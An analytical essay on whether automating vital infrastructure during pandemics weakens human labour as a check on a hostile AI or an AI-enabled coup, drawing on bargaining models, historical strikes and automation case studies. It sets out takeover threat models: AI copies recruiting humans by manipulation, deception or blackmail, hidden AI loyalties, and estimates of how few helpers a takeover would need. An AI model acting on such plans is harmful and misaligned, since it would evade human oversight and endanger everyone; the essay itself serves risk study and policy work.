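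### An AI that wants control can keep the workers

Conquerors seldom kill the people they want to rule. The Existential Risk Observatory made this point against RAND with the example of Rotterdam, where bombing in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. The comparison slightly overstates how easily an AI could do the same, because a German army was already in the country and an AI would need some equivalent. But it does show that the number of people an attacker has to kill is a poor measure of how much control it can gain.

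A hostile AI might not have to conquer anyone to get human labour. The Live Science opinion piece *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* notes that people already build server farms, expand chip production, find more electricity and mine rare earths. An AI that wanted more of these things would only need people to carry on. Human labour works as a check only if workers know there is something to refuse, and a power-station technician whose shift looks the same as last week's has no reason to walk out.

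Even a technician who did know would face an unpleasant choice. A power station supplies both the data centre and the hospital down the road, so its staff cannot easily withhold their work from one without withholding it from the other. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related problem that arises when finance, logistics, medicine or infrastructure comes to rely on an AI. The people responsible may still have the legal authority to switch it off, and even the physical access, but be reluctant to do so because nothing else can do the job. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest independent fallback systems, human staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for changing over. A pandemic planner would also want some of these measures, but not the reliance on human staff.

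Suppose that workers do understand the situation and can act together. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple bargaining model to ask how far their leverage would protect them. Humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive at least a minimum share, $\bar{x}$, which keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, the AI's productivity drops to a fraction $\theta$ of its full level. This fraction measures the AI's independence: at 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it does not need them. Another quantity, $x_h$, is the share that would leave humans exactly as well off as they were before AI. If the AI does not care about humans at all, and humans cannot threaten it with anything worse than the end of cooperation, a division that leaves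 both sides better off exists only when

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Without human help, the AI could keep all the resources and produce at the reduced rate $\theta$, so it will never give up more than $1 - \theta$ of them for that help. If AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, then under the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, people would need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. If a fifth is also enough to keep them working, a deal can benefit both sides until the AI can do 80% as well alone. At 90%, the AI would give up at most a tenth, half of what people need, even though their work would still be useful to it.

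The inequality shows only that a good deal exists, and an AI with a strong bargaining position might not agree to it. In Mohseni's illustrative path, the AI's bargaining power grows with its capability, and humans fall below their old standard of living before the AI reaches the level of independence in the formula. For part of the path, humans are still necessary but receive just enough to sustain their labour, and they are worse off than if AI had never existed.

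Nobody has measured these quantities, and Mohseni chose the path to illustrate the result, so the model cannot predict when humans would lose leverage. Most of its results also favour humans by treating humanity as a single bargainer, while real workers would have to organise. Humans might do better if they could inflict large losses on the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni includes this possibility but assumes that any such losses shrink relative to the AI's output as AI becomes more capable.

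*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful about dependence. If AI systems need human upkeep, and people maintain the systems that treat them well, those systems will multiply faster. This works only as long as people keep choosing which systems to maintain and the systems keep needing them. A software company can retire a model that misbehaves, but a grid technician can hardly cut power to one model and not another in the same data centre, so the workers whom a pandemic programme would replace probably contribute little to this kind of selection.

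### Paying, tricking and forcing people to help

An AI that met organised resistance could try to recruit individuals. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* imagines several hundred million copies of an AI, each about as able as a human working remotely, all coordinating against humanity. The copies would have no bodies, so they would recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property. Because humans would officially own the property, the authorities might struggle to detect the danger or respond to it.

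The AI in Karnofsky's scenario needs only a few allies, because it is looking for somewhere safe to run while it makes money, designs weapons and sets up factories. He says much less about who would maintain the electricity supply, presumably because the ordinary economy is still running and the AI can buy electricity like any other customer. Human labour would restrain this AI very little in the early stages, but would matter more if people discovered the plot and tried to cut off its supplies.

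When Karnofsky wrote, an AI hiring people on its own account was hypothetical. In February 2026 a start-up called RentAHuman opened a website where AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can hire people. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an agent searches for people by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays when somebody has done it. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. RentAHuman's entry on the website of the investor Y Combinator also mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

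Most of the activity is less impressive. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports an analysis of 779 listings on the site by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from humans, 72 from agents and 31 from "other". Somebody in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours holding up a sign that said an AI had hired them, but the client was an artist testing the platform. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

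The site's labels may undercount AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings that were public on 20 February 2026 and found that 99 had come through channels built for software. People can use those channels too, so some of the 99 posters may not have been agents. But the site labelled them all as human, which left applicants with no reliable way to tell who or what would be employing them. Applicants were still keen, with the median listing offering $25 per worker and attracting 29 applications.

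Mehta and Deshkumar also found that workers see a description of the task but not its purpose. This matters more for the labour check than the number of agents does. A person who photographs a building or collects a parcel for $25 has not decided to help a hostile AI, so people's willingness to help one is irrelevant. Some of the listings were plainly for fraud or for getting round security checks. Simple keyword rules, which the site was not using, would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. Screening could catch crude requests like these, but it would have trouble detecting a harmful project divided into harmless errands.

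None of this shows that an AI could hire a chip factory's staff over the internet. Factories and power stations have locked gates, permanent employees and managers who ask questions. An AI that already managed such a place could more easily get work done by issuing work orders, since most employees follow orders that look normal. Forcing people to do skilled work would be harder, because they can do it badly on purpose and take the threat to the police as evidence. Coercion probably works best on a few people in important positions, or once the police can no longer stop it.

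In the earpiece workforce that Cotra and Lee discussed, an AI would supply the knowledge through cameras and earpieces, so a person with no training could stand in for a technician. The AI could then recruit anyone within reach of the site, which would make a strike by the technicians much less effective. This works only for jobs where instructions are enough. If Lee is right about unwritten knowledge in chip-making, the AI would have to learn it from the experts before it could dictate it to anyone else. He also thinks a society that worked this way would need tens of millions of people.

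### How few helpers would be enough?

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted them. Cotra wants researchers to map the AI production chain, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes. She thinks it matters a great deal whether the AI needs a million people or a thousand, because once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of "coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for a takeover.

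To see why, suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30 million people have the skills to keep the AI production chain running, and that 0.1% of them would knowingly work for a hostile AI. The AI would then have 30,000 helpers. The table shows how useful they would be as automation reduces the number of workers the AI needs.

| Workers the AI needs | What 30,000 helpers provide |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.3% of the workforce |
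| 1 million | 3% |
| 100,000 | 30% |
| 30,000 | All of it |
| 1,000 | 30 candidates for each job |

If the AI needs 10 million workers, the helpers are too few and everyone else can stop it by staying at home, but if it needs only 1,000, the helpers are enough and it can ignore everyone else. People are equally loyal to humanity in the first and last rows, so the difference comes from how many workers the AI needs.

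In this example, the check fails while 30,000 people are still at work, long before automation is complete. But automation has removed 99.7% of the 10 million jobs by then, so the check lasts through most of the process if the AI has to rely on people who knowingly take its side. It fails much earlier if the AI can pay or mislead them. If 1% would help, it fails at 300,000 workers. If nearly everyone helps because nobody knows what the work is for, the check never works, whatever the level of automation.

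Recruiting openly also risks exposing the AI, because people who refuse can report it. To find 1,000 willing helpers at a rate of one in a thousand, it would have to approach about a million people. If 1% of them reported the approach, the authorities would receive 10,000 reports. An AI might reduce that number by predicting who would agree, and reports would matter little if it already controlled the authorities. Otherwise, the risk of being reported may restrain an AI more than a shortage of willing helpers, and it gives the AI a strong reason to deceive people rather than recruit them openly.

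The example also treats workers as interchangeable, which makes recruitment look too easy. Suppose the AI needs at least one willing person for each of 20 essential jobs, and only 1,000 people in the world can do each one. If 0.1% are willing and each person decides independently, the chance of finding someone for any given job is about 63%, and the chance of filling all 20 is about 1 in 10,000. If better pay or a good cover story raises the willing share to 1%, the chance of filling all 20 is about 99.9%. A few small groups of specialists can therefore restrain an AI more than millions of other workers can, but only while the specialists are very hard to recruit and their jobs can't be done by robots or by untrained people following the AI's instructions through an earpiece.

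A pandemic programme should therefore be judged by which jobs it automates as well as how many. Replacing a few hundred grid operators with robots might help a hostile AI more than replacing a million meat packers, because grid operation is one of the jobs it would find hardest to fill. Pandemic planners also worry most about workers with rare skills. If they chose what to automate on that basis, they would pick some of the same jobs that make an AI dependent on people.

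## Does needing workers restrain people who would misuse AI?

An aspiring dictator with an obedient AI has a different labour problem from an AI acting for itself. The dictator does not have to replace humanity, but still needs someone to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep the electricity running, which until now has taken a great many people. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen once this work no longer requires so many people.

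### Soldiers, officials and everyone else

If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and the wider workforce, a leader could insist on AI that obeys only them. That leader would need no supporters to launch a coup and would owe nobody anything afterwards. AI could also replace any allies who had helped.

The leader might not have to win this argument in public. Developers could give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI tells it to build such a loyalty into the next generation, and no one else knows. A small group with sole access to the best AI could also use it to design weapons or hack into an army's robots. Raising a private army today takes many people a long time, and one of them is likely to talk, but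 an automated factory could build drones with nobody there to report it.

Soldiers matter most on the day of a coup. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that soldiers also help everyone else find out who is in charge. If someone claims on the radio to be the new president, officials can call soldiers they know and ask. With a robot army, who is in charge depends on who has administrator access to the robots.

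Officials can obstruct a leader at other times, though one of Forethought's examples also shows the limits of this. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line then fired the prosecutor, although the refusals hurt Nixon badly because the public heard about them.

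A pandemic programme would mostly automate economic work, which matters least on the day of a coup and more in the months afterwards.

| Labour | What a ruler needs it for | What a pandemic programme would probably automate |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Seizing power and putting down resistance | Little, unless the programme covers guarding and policing |
| Administrative | Collecting taxes, enforcing laws, running elections | Some clerical work, though people can do much of it from home |
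| Economic | Food, water, power, freight and revenue | Repairs, plant operation, deliveries and food processing |

The exception in the first row could be important. Law enforcement is among the services that Gopal and colleagues would protect first, and a planner could reasonably conclude that patrol robots are safer than officers, who catch diseases. But the programme would then replace people whose refusal can stop a coup. Automated enforcement of quarantine raises a similar problem, because governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers fully.

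Robots that a utility buys for repairs might not stay at the utility, either. Forethought recommends judging robots by what they could do rather than by what their owner bought them for. General-purpose robots that somebody could quickly turn into a fighting force would then need safeguards like those for military robots.

The risk also depends on when automation is introduced. Forethought lists pandemics among the crises that might lead heads of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight from legislatures or the public. This is a reason to avoid improvising automation during an outbreak and, to some extent, to prepare it beforehand, when a legislature has time to ask who will control the machines.

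### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people could lose this protection even without a coup. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human participation. The argument runs roughly as follows, with explanations from Duvenaud, a co-author.

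1. Governments and firms treat people fairly well partly because they need their work, their taxes and their military service.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work. Competition then pushes firms and governments to use it, including those that would prefer to keep people.
3. Governments come to draw their revenue from AI and its owners, and not from wages. Neglecting citizens costs them less than it used to, and so does a strike.
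4. People can still vote, but a government that no longer needs them has less reason to listen and may find their demands a nuisance.
5. Losses in one area make losses elsewhere harder to reverse. People without economic power have less influence over politics and culture, and so less chance of getting their economic power back.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. He expects the slow and fast dangers to occur together, with people gradually losing touch with an automated state until a coup, or something like one, finishes the process.

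David Krueger, another co-author, had already made the economic part of this argument with Andrew Critch in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually known as ARCHES. They warned that an economy run by and for machines could leave humanity without leverage in trade, because it would have nothing the other side wants.

Taxes give a state another reason to look after its workers. *Extreme power concentration* cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe democracy as a bargain between capitalists and labour. It predicts that many states living off AI would resemble oil states. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and that a core reason is their governments' lack of incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi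 Arabia and Oman, where most citizens have a decent living from oil money but very little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So people may lose their influence over a government that doesn't need them long before they lose their income, though strong institutions can sometimes protect that influence.

### What a general strike would cost

The economist Restrepo (2025) models the loss of leverage more precisely in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can eventually do every job, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and policing. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, "supplementary", and people may go on doing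 it indefinitely.

In the model, firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. Let $Q$ be the economy's computing power and $H$ the computing power it would take to reproduce everything that human workers do. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

$$Y = A(Q + H),$$

where $A$ is the output from one unit of computing power. Workers earn $AH$ in total, which is what it would cost to replace them, so their share of income is $H/(Q+H)$. As $Q$ grows, that share tends to zero even though wages do not. Restrepo shows that total wages would even be at least as high as before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

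Restrepo does not discuss strikes, but the formula implies that they would lose nearly all their force. It adds human work to machine work, so if everyone stopped working, the economy would lose only labour's share of output. If machines contributed 99 times as much as people, a general strike would reduce output by 1%. In a standard textbook model of an economy like today's, with labour earning 60% of income, a strike by half the workforce reduces output by about a third, and a strike by everyone reduces it to zero. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed", so people in the future he describes could be well paid and still have almost no leverage.

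The model describes where such an economy ends up, but not when. It also assumes competitive markets in which everyone is paid the value their work adds, so it cannot show what a tyrant would do. The transition to that end state may be more relevant to a pandemic programme. If progress in AI software sets the pace of automation, workers whose jobs cannot yet be automated may earn a large premium until those jobs are automated too. A programme that automated most of a power station might therefore give the few remaining operators more leverage, though a ruler would also find it easier to buy the loyalty of five operators than of five hundred.

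The bottleneck jobs in Restrepo's model closely match those on the list of vital workers. In his model, markets would eventually automate these jobs anyway, so a pandemic programme would mainly change the order in which they are automated, starting with those where a stoppage does the most damage.

### Could property protect people instead?

Davidson, who co-wrote the coups report, doubts the slow version. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people who own capital would still earn income from it. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and guesses that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely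 as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks society could respond to a gradual problem as it appeared.

This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it does little to reduce the concern about misuse. Davidson agrees that states would lose an incentive to serve citizens whose work they did not need, and that a small number of owners, executives and officials could gain at everyone else's expense. Most people would be in much the same position whether humanity as a whole lost control or a small group gained at their expense.

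Duvenaud doubts that owning capital would be as safe as earning wages. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but still missed out on most of the new wealth. Somebody who can work can also recover from losing their savings, whereas somebody who lives on capital might never recover from losing it.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that a lone individual has never had any bargaining power against a whole society. He argues that society could rob almost anyone but hardly ever does, because people do not collude enough. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude better, especially American systems with Chinese ones, so he expects checks and balances to last. This is a good reply to the worry that humanity will lose out to AI in general. It works less well against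 Forethought's scenario, because collusion has been hard partly because it took so many people, and in that scenario millions of copies of an AI obey the same person and do not need to collude.

Others think that property could be secure for reasons unrelated to labour. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes that AI systems own property too. They would then have a reason not to take humans' property, because doing so might disrupt capital markets in general, and humans could live entirely on income from what they own. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, quotes several people who find this kind of confidence in property rights baffling. One of them, Oliver Habryka, points out that property rights have not survived changes of this size in the past. Many autocrats today respect property to attract investors, but a human ruler whose AI could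 build and run whatever the state needed would have less need for investors as well as for workers.

Another criticism is that the slow version is too optimistic about the present. According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, the argument depends on institutions serving people well enough today for them to notice and correct mistakes. If institutions already serve people badly, their need for labour has protected people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Duvenaud partly agrees. He thinks human control over states is already weak, and gives North Korea, which also needs its workers, as the extreme case.

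### When workers have refused

On 13 March 1920, a right-wing brigade marched into Berlin and installed an official named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army's commanders would not fight the rebels, so the elected government fled. Trade unions and Social Democrats called a general strike, and as many as 12 million people joined it. Berlin lost its trains, trams, gas and electricity. Civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up after four days.

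The Kapp Putsch is probably the clearest case of workers defeating a coup, but the strikers had a lot of help. The legitimate government still existed, officials also refused to cooperate, and many army officers were waiting to see who would win. It is hard to say whether the strike would have been enough on its own. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the government buildings but almost nobody to govern with, and AI workers could solve that problem for someone attempting a coup today.

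Twelve years later, in July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen removed the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Union and Social Democratic leaders considered a general strike but decided against it, partly because more than five million Germans were unemployed and could have taken the strikers' jobs. A large stock of general-purpose robots would help a ruler today much as mass unemployment helped Papen.

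In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupiers. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, and nonviolent campaigns did better when members of the security forces stopped obeying orders. Cause and effect are hard to separate because soldiers also tend to desert rulers who are already losing. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had dropped to about a third after 2010. Still, the link between defections and success suggests that replacing soldiers and police with machines would weaken resistance more than replacing water workers.

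Myanmar's experience was similar. After the army seized power in February 2021, doctors, bank clerks, railway staff and civil servants stopped work in huge numbers. Many households also stopped paying their electricity bills, which cost the generals money without cutting off anyone's power. Security forces evicted striking railway workers from their state housing. Most soldiers remained loyal, and the generals stayed in power.

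Workers have also kept serving rulers they had strong reasons to resist. During the German occupation, Dutch railway staff ran trains that took more than 100,000 Jews on the first part of the journey to the camps. In September 1944, the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help the Allied advance, and about 30,000 railway workers walked out. This time they had a clear instruction and secret wages from the resistance, and liberation seemed only weeks away. The Germans brought in their own crews to run military trains. They also retaliated by blocking food shipments, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people.

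### Could a water crew do it?

These cases suggest that refusal works when people know what they are refusing, can act together, are hard to replace, and can survive the stoppage. Vital workers in a pandemic would meet some of these conditions much better than others.

A coup is usually obvious, so workers would know when to stop work. If automation eroded citizens' influence gradually, workers would have no clear moment to act. No single new pump controller or delivery robot would justify turning off a city's water, and by the time citizens had clearly lost their influence, the crew able to turn it off might be gone.

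Workers would find it harder to act together during an outbreak. They would be working in small groups behind locked gates or alone at home, and they would depend on phone and internet networks that a ruler might control. Crews living on site in the employer's campers could also lose their housing as quickly as Myanmar's railway workers did.

Vital workers are harder to replace, at least where the job takes years to learn, but skill does not always protect them. When about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and kept a reduced schedule flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work. A utility could do the same more easily if it had partly automated its plant and kept a reserve of remote operators, which are sensible precautions against sickness but work equally well against a strike.

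The hardest condition to meet is surviving the stoppage. A strike in water or power gets attention within hours, but it hurts hospitals and households before it hurts a ruler with a generator and a private well. In a lethal outbreak, cutting off the water would also spread the disease. Many crews would refuse to do this to their neighbours, and a ruler could count on that. Withholding things that only the ruler wants, such as bill collection or power for a particular ministry, might work better, but only if crews can separate the ruler's supply from everyone else's.

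Many governments restrict such strikes for this reason. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, accepts limits on strikes in services whose interruption would endanger life, safety or health, including water and electricity. From 1875 to 1971, British law made it a crime for gas and water workers to break their contracts if they knew this would probably cut off the supply. Someone who had just overthrown a government would have little standing to object that a strike was illegal, but workers who have never been allowed to strike may lack the organisation or experience to start then.

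Another argument for giving up this leverage is that the people who hold it can abuse it. In May 1974, loyalist workers in Northern Ireland went on strike to bring down a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Paramilitaries frightened many people into staying at home, but the strikers' strongest leverage came from power-station workers, who cut the electricity supply. The army advised ministers that it could not run the stations without them, and the government fell within two weeks. In Chile, stoppages by truck owners in 1972 and 1973 badly weakened the elected president, Salvador Allende, before the army overthrew him.

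Robots in the power stations might have saved Northern Ireland's government, but they might also have saved Kapp's. The labour check restrains whoever is in charge, and it gives a few hundred engineers a veto that nobody elected them to hold. The best reason to keep it anyway is that Northern Ireland had another power-sharing government 25 years after losing the first, whereas Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely.

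## Which kinds of pandemic automation would remove the need for people?

A pandemic programme could pay for engineers to work from home, for machines that each do one job, or for robots that can do many. Only some of these would let a power station keep running without its engineers, and so end their veto. Four questions help to tell these options apart.

1. Does a person still do the work from somewhere else? If so, that person can still refuse.
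2. How long can the system run before somebody has to repair or resupply it? A plant that can go a weekend without a visit still needs its crew on Monday.
3. Does it cover the AI production chain, or only services for people? A hostile AI gains very little from a machine that bones chickens.
4. Who can command it, and can AI software do so? A simple pump controller follows a few fixed rules, but a robot that accepts new tasks will accept them from anyone who controls its software.

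Automation most weakens human labour as a check on a hostile AI when no person operates the equipment remotely, the equipment lasts for years, it serves power stations, data centres or chip factories, and AI software can give the orders. The table applies these conditions to seven things a pandemic programme might pay for. The times are rough judgements about present-day equipment.

| Equipment | Does a person still do the work from elsewhere? | Time before someone must come | What it serves | Who can command it |
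|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control room | Yes, nearly all of it | Until something breaks | Whatever the plant serves | Operators, and any person or software with their network access |
| Automated water plant | Partly; staff supervise and answer alarms | About a day | Almost only people | Fixed control rules, and staff who can change the settings |
| Driverless food freight | Partly; one supervisor watches several trucks | Less than a day | Mostly people, though trucks can carry other goods | The truck company's software and supervisors |
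| Farm and food-processing machines | Seldom; workers are usually on site | Hours to days | People | The farmer or factory, and sometimes the maker through software updates |
| Power-line repair robots | Usually a worker close by | One job | Homes and data centres | The worker at the controls |
| Data-centre maintenance robots | Technicians supervise, mostly on site | Hours to days | AI directly | The data centre's owner, and AI software if the owner connects it |
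| Stockpiled general-purpose robots | Sometimes; a person can steer one remotely | Perhaps days | Any job the owner gives them | Whoever controls their software, including an AI |

Some of these machines hardly affect the labour check. JR West, a Japanese railway company, repairs the wires above its tracks with a truck-mounted robot that has humanoid arms, and a worker in a cockpit on the truck controls every movement. This protects the worker from falls and electric shocks, and a closed cockpit also helps prevent infection. But the robot can't work without the worker, who can still refuse to operate it.

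Stockpiled general-purpose robots are the hardest to judge, because most of the answers depend on what their owner decides later.

### A truck, a data centre and a sewage works

Companies already run automated freight, data-centre and water equipment, and it is possible to see what their staff still do.

In June 2026 PepsiCo and the driverless-truck company Gatik announced what they described as the largest commercial deployment of autonomous freight so far. The trucks serve about 250 shops in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, according to the trade news site FreightWaves, and Gatik has run trucks with nobody in the cab since June 2025. The fleet has 41 trucks, according to *PepsiCo Deploys Driverless Truck Fleet* (2026) by NACS, the US convenience-store association. PepsiCo workers meet the trucks at the shops and unload them.

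The trucks also need support from other people. Gatik's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for police and fire crews, describes remote supervisors who stay in constant contact with the trucks and make decisions for them in very unusual situations. Each supervisor looks after several trucks and can stop them but does not drive them. If a truck develops a fault, it pulls over where it can, and the supervisors diagnose the problem and send a repair team or a tow truck if necessary. After any collision, the truck stays where it is until somebody reaches it. The trucks also burn diesel, so somebody has to keep them fuelled.

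PepsiCo hopes the trucks will make its transport network more resilient, but in an outbreak they would replace drivers, who work alone in a cab and are already among the safer vital workers. The risk is greater in shops and warehouses, where people handle goods together, and driverless trucks would not automate that work. The trucks would help a great deal if drivers were dying or refusing to leave home, but much less if there were too few people to unload the goods.

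An AI trying to move spare parts without drivers could make some use of Gatik's trucks, which can carry circuit boards as well as food. But the trucks keep to fixed routes, mostly between warehouses and shops, and a person receives each delivery. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Lee expected a similar arrangement across the economy, with companies hiring people to unload self-driving trucks and fix robots.

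Gatik's trucks still have cabs, so an employee can climb in after a breakdown and drive away. *Lidl and Einride put Germany’s first cab-less electric truck on public roads* (Salisbury, 2026) describes a truck without a cab that delivers to a Lidl supermarket. Removing the cab makes it harder for people to take the job back, because a driver would have nowhere to sit, and it doesn't make the software any better at driving.

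Data-centre robots would be far more useful to an AI, but they are less advanced. Meta has been testing several kinds in Iowa and Ohio, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. A pair of two-armed robots has been practising on network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Other machines restart servers or push components back into their sockets. An AI whose technicians had died would need robots to do this sort of work within days or weeks.

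For now, the robots still need technicians. The cabling robots are slower than people and work under supervision, and staff have to move some machines between buildings by hand. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras cannot tell a green light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots cannot do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 AI servers require. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

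One Meta worker thought that a successful cabling robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. This would be very valuable in a pandemic, when a data centre might have only a few healthy technicians. An AI trying to outlive humanity would still need people for the other 20%. Meta does not seem to expect to do without people soon, because it has also started programmes meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

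Water treatment is much easier to automate, because most of the minute-to-minute work consists of adjusting pumps, valves and doses. Control Global's *Inland Empire wastewater plant multitasks* (2025) describes a sewage works in southern California that has staff for ten hours a day and can run unattended for the other fourteen because of better control software. But the staff come back every morning to deal with whatever has gone wrong, and a three-month outbreak is about 150 times as long as one of these unattended periods.

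Rules for unattended plants rely on people to fix the problems that software detects. The Wisconsin Administrative Code calls for alarms that cover flooding, intruders, power failures and wrong chemical doses, and for an operations manual naming the people who should respond. As utilities add AI to these controls, Newton (2026), in *Building The Augmented Operator*, advises managers to keep their certified operators and train them to supervise the automation and question its outputs.

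### Three months and thirty years

A pandemic planner wants a plant to survive an emergency, perhaps the three months that Mulhall and colleagues modelled, and can manage with spare parts and stored supplies. An AI that had killed everyone would need its power stations for decades, so it would eventually have to make new parts, which takes a whole industrial economy.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a plant has 100 essential parts, that each fails on average once in ten years, and that failures happen at random and independently. With nobody to repair anything, the chance that the plant is still running after $t$ years is

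$$e^{-100t/10}.$$

The owner could improve those odds by installing a second copy of every part, which takes over automatically if the original fails. The plant would then stop only if both copies of the same part had failed. If both copies age at the same rate, the chance that it is still running becomes

$$\left(1-\left(1-e^{-t/10}\right)^2\right)^{100}.$$

| Time without any repairs | One copy of each part | Two copies of each part |
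|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 94% |
| 1 year | Less than 0.01% | 40% |
| 2 years | Almost nil | 4% |
| 5 years | Almost nil | Almost nil |

Duplicating the parts would probably let a plant survive an emergency in which it would otherwise probably fail, but it would barely help an AI with a thirty-year plan. The real benefit would be smaller than the table suggests, because a flood or a software fault can disable both copies at once, but duplication would still help more over three months than over several years.

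Fuel follows a similar pattern. A gas-fired power station stops soon after its gas supply is cut off. A nuclear station can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and a solar farm needs no fuel. Any of them could serve a town through a three-month outbreak if fuel supplies continued, but only the solar farm would still have its energy source in the tenth year without refuelling, and by then many of its electronics would need replacing.

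Some parts are very hard to replace even without a pandemic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a new grid transformer can take years to obtain. According to AI Impacts, AI processors last about five to seven years. A data centre could therefore get through an outbreak on its existing chips, but it would need new ones within a decade.

Robots that can do repairs narrow the gap because they can install a plant's spare parts, but they also break down. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. 10,000 such robots would need about 1,400 repairs a day. If another robot could do each repair in half a day, only about 7% of the robots would be busy with repairs at any time, but they would use up 130,000 replacement motors in three months and more than five million in ten years.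 A government could store a three-month supply in a warehouse, but a ten-year supply would need a motor factory, along with the mines and steelworks that supply it.

A government could therefore make its infrastructure run unattended through a pandemic without coming close to building a self-sufficient AI. A possible exception is the case Cotra worries about, in which an AI has the necessary skills but too few robots when the technicians die. Three months of unattended electricity would give that AI more time, which might be enough if it already had robot factories. If it had only a few thousand clumsy robots, the extra months would just delay its failure.

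Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that first cripples humanity and then gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, over periods much longer than a human life. Working this slowly, it would need fewer robots. But it would have to keep at least some computers, power and robots running throughout, so an installation that can repair itself on a small scale could be more dangerous than a national grid that can run for a season without maintenance.

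### What homes and data centres share

Automating a power station to keep hospitals supplied with electricity would also keep the data centre on the same grid supplied. Grid operators balance supply and demand for everyone connected. Long-distance communications cables also carry both hospital records and AI traffic. Automating the core of either network therefore protects people in a pandemic and reduces an AI's need for workers.

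The overlap is smaller near people's homes. Large data centres usually take power from high-voltage lines, whereas households rely on local wires and small transformers. A robot that could repair only local wires would be very useful after a storm, but a hostile AI wouldn't need it. Lee lists replacing fibre-optic cable on telephone poles among the scattered jobs for which AI would still need people. This probably overstates the AI's difficulties, since many of those cables lead to homes and offices that an AI with no humans to serve could leave disconnected.

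Food and drinking water serve people almost exclusively. Power stations, chip factories and many data centres use a lot of water, mostly for cooling or cleaning, but they don't need it to be safe to drink. As long as an AI relies on human technicians, it also relies indirectly on the farms that feed them. Automating those farms would keep the technicians alive without reducing the number the AI needed.

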